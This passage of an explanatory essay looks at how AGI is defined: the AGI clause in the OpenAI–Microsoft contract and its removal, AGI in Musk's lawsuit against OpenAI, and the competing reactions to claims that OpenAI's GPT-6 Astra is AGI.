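Two months later the companies changed the agreement again. The table compares the terms OpenAI announced in October 2025 with those Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27, 2026.

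| Right or payment | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |

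The April announcement doesn't contain the word "AGI", but it states that OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* interprets it the same way. Both are clearly right about the payments and the exclusivity, but the announcement leaves open whether a declaration of AGI could still end Microsoft's access to research methods before 2030.

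Both companies had practical reasons to remove the trigger. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explains that OpenAI could now sell its models through Microsoft's rivals, and that Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling them. Ending a contract at AGI can be convenient while AGI seems distant and uncertain, but it becomes a problem once one side thinks AGI is about to arrive. Altman had already told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer making deals that stop at AGI, because he expected it soon.

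AGI may still matter in OpenAI's contract with Amazon. According to Reuters, The Information reported that part of Amazon's investment could depend on whether OpenAI achieves AGI or sells shares to the public.

### Who judges, which jobs and which workers

The 2019 contract's definition looks measurable because governments already track jobs and wages. But suppose the October 2025 terms had still applied when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and OpenAI had declared it AGI.

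The panel would first have needed a list of jobs. The definition doesn't exclude physical work such as nursing and plumbing, but Astra would have had a much better chance if the list left it out.

For each job, the experts would then have had to choose which workers to compare with Astra, because "outperforms humans" could refer to the typical bookkeeper or to the best one in the country.

Even with both lists settled, the evidence could have supported either company, because AI had matched professionals on most of the tasks in GDPval but on few of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI's lawyers would presumably have argued that the panel should use tests like GDPval, and Microsoft's that it should use tests like the Remote Labor Index.

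Reuters adds that it may be impossible to measure how well a system performs at work without deploying it there. For example, if the law doesn't let an AI prescribe drugs, no hospital can have a record of how well it does so. The panel would have had to either leave medicine out or rely on simulations.

Insurers have dealt with a similar problem. Investors in a catastrophe bond receive payments for agreeing to cover part of the losses from a rare disaster. Some early bonds had vague terms, and after a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders had a five-year legal dispute over what the bond covered. Newer bonds often use a trigger that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a particular place. A company that buys an experimental drug may likewise agree to pay more if regulators approve it by a certain date.

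No instrument measures AGI, and no regulator approves it. The companies could have written their own trigger by listing 50 occupations, naming the workers for comparison and hiring the graders in advance. This would have made the contract much easier to apply, though they would still have had to agree on the list. They chose dates instead, which don't depend on anyone judging whether AGI has arrived.

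### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made the contract public, but the case didn't depend on whether any model was AGI. Musk sued in 2024, and by the 2026 trial he wanted the court to limit OpenAI's transformation from a charity into a commercial company, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026).

Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its mission to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, so AGI came up constantly in the case. He also testified that the founders had discussed a for-profit arm that would cease to exist once AGI was "figured out" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). To enforce such a promise, a court would need to know what "figured out" means.

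The jury didn't have to settle this. The Information's *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said the question was whether there had been a breach of charitable trust, which means misusing money or property given for a charitable purpose. She told jurors "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI.

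In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans". This leaves out the charter's reference to economically valuable work, so it doesn't specify what the AI has to be better at. The shorter description was enough to describe a mission in court, but it would have been useless in the contract with Microsoft.

### "AGI has arrived"

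By the time OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, its payments to Microsoft no longer depended on AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected people to later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to Astra. He was more direct in an interview that AGI Society quotes, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

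Brockman did not define AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he praised Alan Turing for replacing the vague question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test that people could carry out, and he agreed with the interviewer that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled. His examples are the best clue to what he meant. Information Age reports that he stressed Astra's ability to fill out forms, work through spreadsheets and move between web pages, often at superhuman speed. These are office tasks, so he seems closer to the coworker definition.

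OpenAI was launching a product and had been preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had an obvious interest in the claim. Altman was less enthusiastic, and had recently called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had earlier set a different goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that they said they would "define what that means" rather than seek a definition of AGI that satisfied everyone. That goal is more specific, but it has the same weakness as the original Microsoft contract if OpenAI also decides when it has been met.

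On September 6, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that his post said Astra was trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and that he had deleted an earlier version that said 300,000. He also said that 400,000 more were coming, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026).

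Huang had already announced AGI on a podcast in March 2026, when he defined it as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. His September post didn't mention this definition. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that such a company remained "a hypothetical" until an AI agent, or one person with an AI model, had built one.

Huang's definition is based on work, but it doesn't fit the coworker definition well. Very few experts have founded a billion-dollar company, and those who have usually needed employees, investors and good timing. Huang's definition also doesn't test generality, because a single popular app can be worth a billion dollars.

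One cryptocurrency executive called Huang the "most credible referee". Huang knows a great deal about the industry, but his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, and it had just reported $96 billion in revenue for one quarter. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* makes this point in its title. His financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but it means his word adds little to the test results, which other people can check.

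### What the replies took AGI to mean

Most of the researchers who replied did not think Astra was AGI, but they were applying different standards.

Toby Walsh applied the strict form of the human-level definition. He told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched *all* human cognitive abilities, and that he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" that it couldn't. This is essentially Legg's test for minimal AGI, with a child as the standard. Walsh was making a prediction and didn't name a task that Astra had failed.

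ARC Prize, which defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns, did not treat Astra's success on its games as AGI. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, also judges AI by how it learns. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and have read far less, yet learn and reason much better. No human could meet that standard, so it fits neither of the two definitions.

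Gary Marcus uses a list of tasks to judge whether AGI has arrived. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He pointed to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had bet on at the end of 2024. As far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. AGI Society reports that the two men consider success at eight of the ten strong evidence of generality.

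According to Roytburg, the list makes the idea of a well-educated adult concrete. Some of the tasks fit that idea, such as laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. But another is to write an Oscar-caliber screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adult could do. The list therefore mixes the human-level definition with a standard higher than that of the coworker definition. An AI that passed eight of the tasks would be remarkable, but one that passed only the ordinary ones might still be as generally intelligent as an ordinary person.

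Goertzel told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do on his own, though it worked faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Most people can't do what Goertzel, an experienced AI researcher, does, so the first remark would count in Astra's favor by the coworker definition. Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first language models, so by his dating the September announcements came several years late. He thinks language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it also gains much broader abilities.

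Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans OpenAI meant by "smarter than humans", smarter at what, and with which tools. She told Information Age that no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge Astra by, so she didn't believe it had achieved AGI. Her questions are good, but the lack of a stable definition is more a reason to withhold judgment than to conclude that Astra isn't AGI.

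The AGI Society, which is linked to the field's conference and journal, took a similar position without giving a verdict. On September 10 it noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. It then listed Astra's results beside many proposed tests, from Turing's to Nilsson's employment test, and found no direct evidence about Astra for several of them.

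The economist Basil Halperin would rather look at interest rates than ask experts. If AI is about to make people much richer, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth adds about one point to real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates, so the growth that AI company leaders sometimes predict could bring real rates close to 10 percent. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, but he told Roytburg that current rates don't indicate that kind of growth is coming.

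Halperin's measure has the advantage that investors lose money if they are wrong, while Brockman and Huang risk little by announcing AGI too early. But the measure tracks expected growth rather than intelligence. An AI with the abilities of an ordinary person might barely affect interest rates, particularly if running it cost more than hiring a person. Investors can also be wrong for years. In 2023, Halperin co-wrote an analysis arguing that markets didn't expect transformative AI for decades, and AI has since improved much faster than most forecasters predicted.
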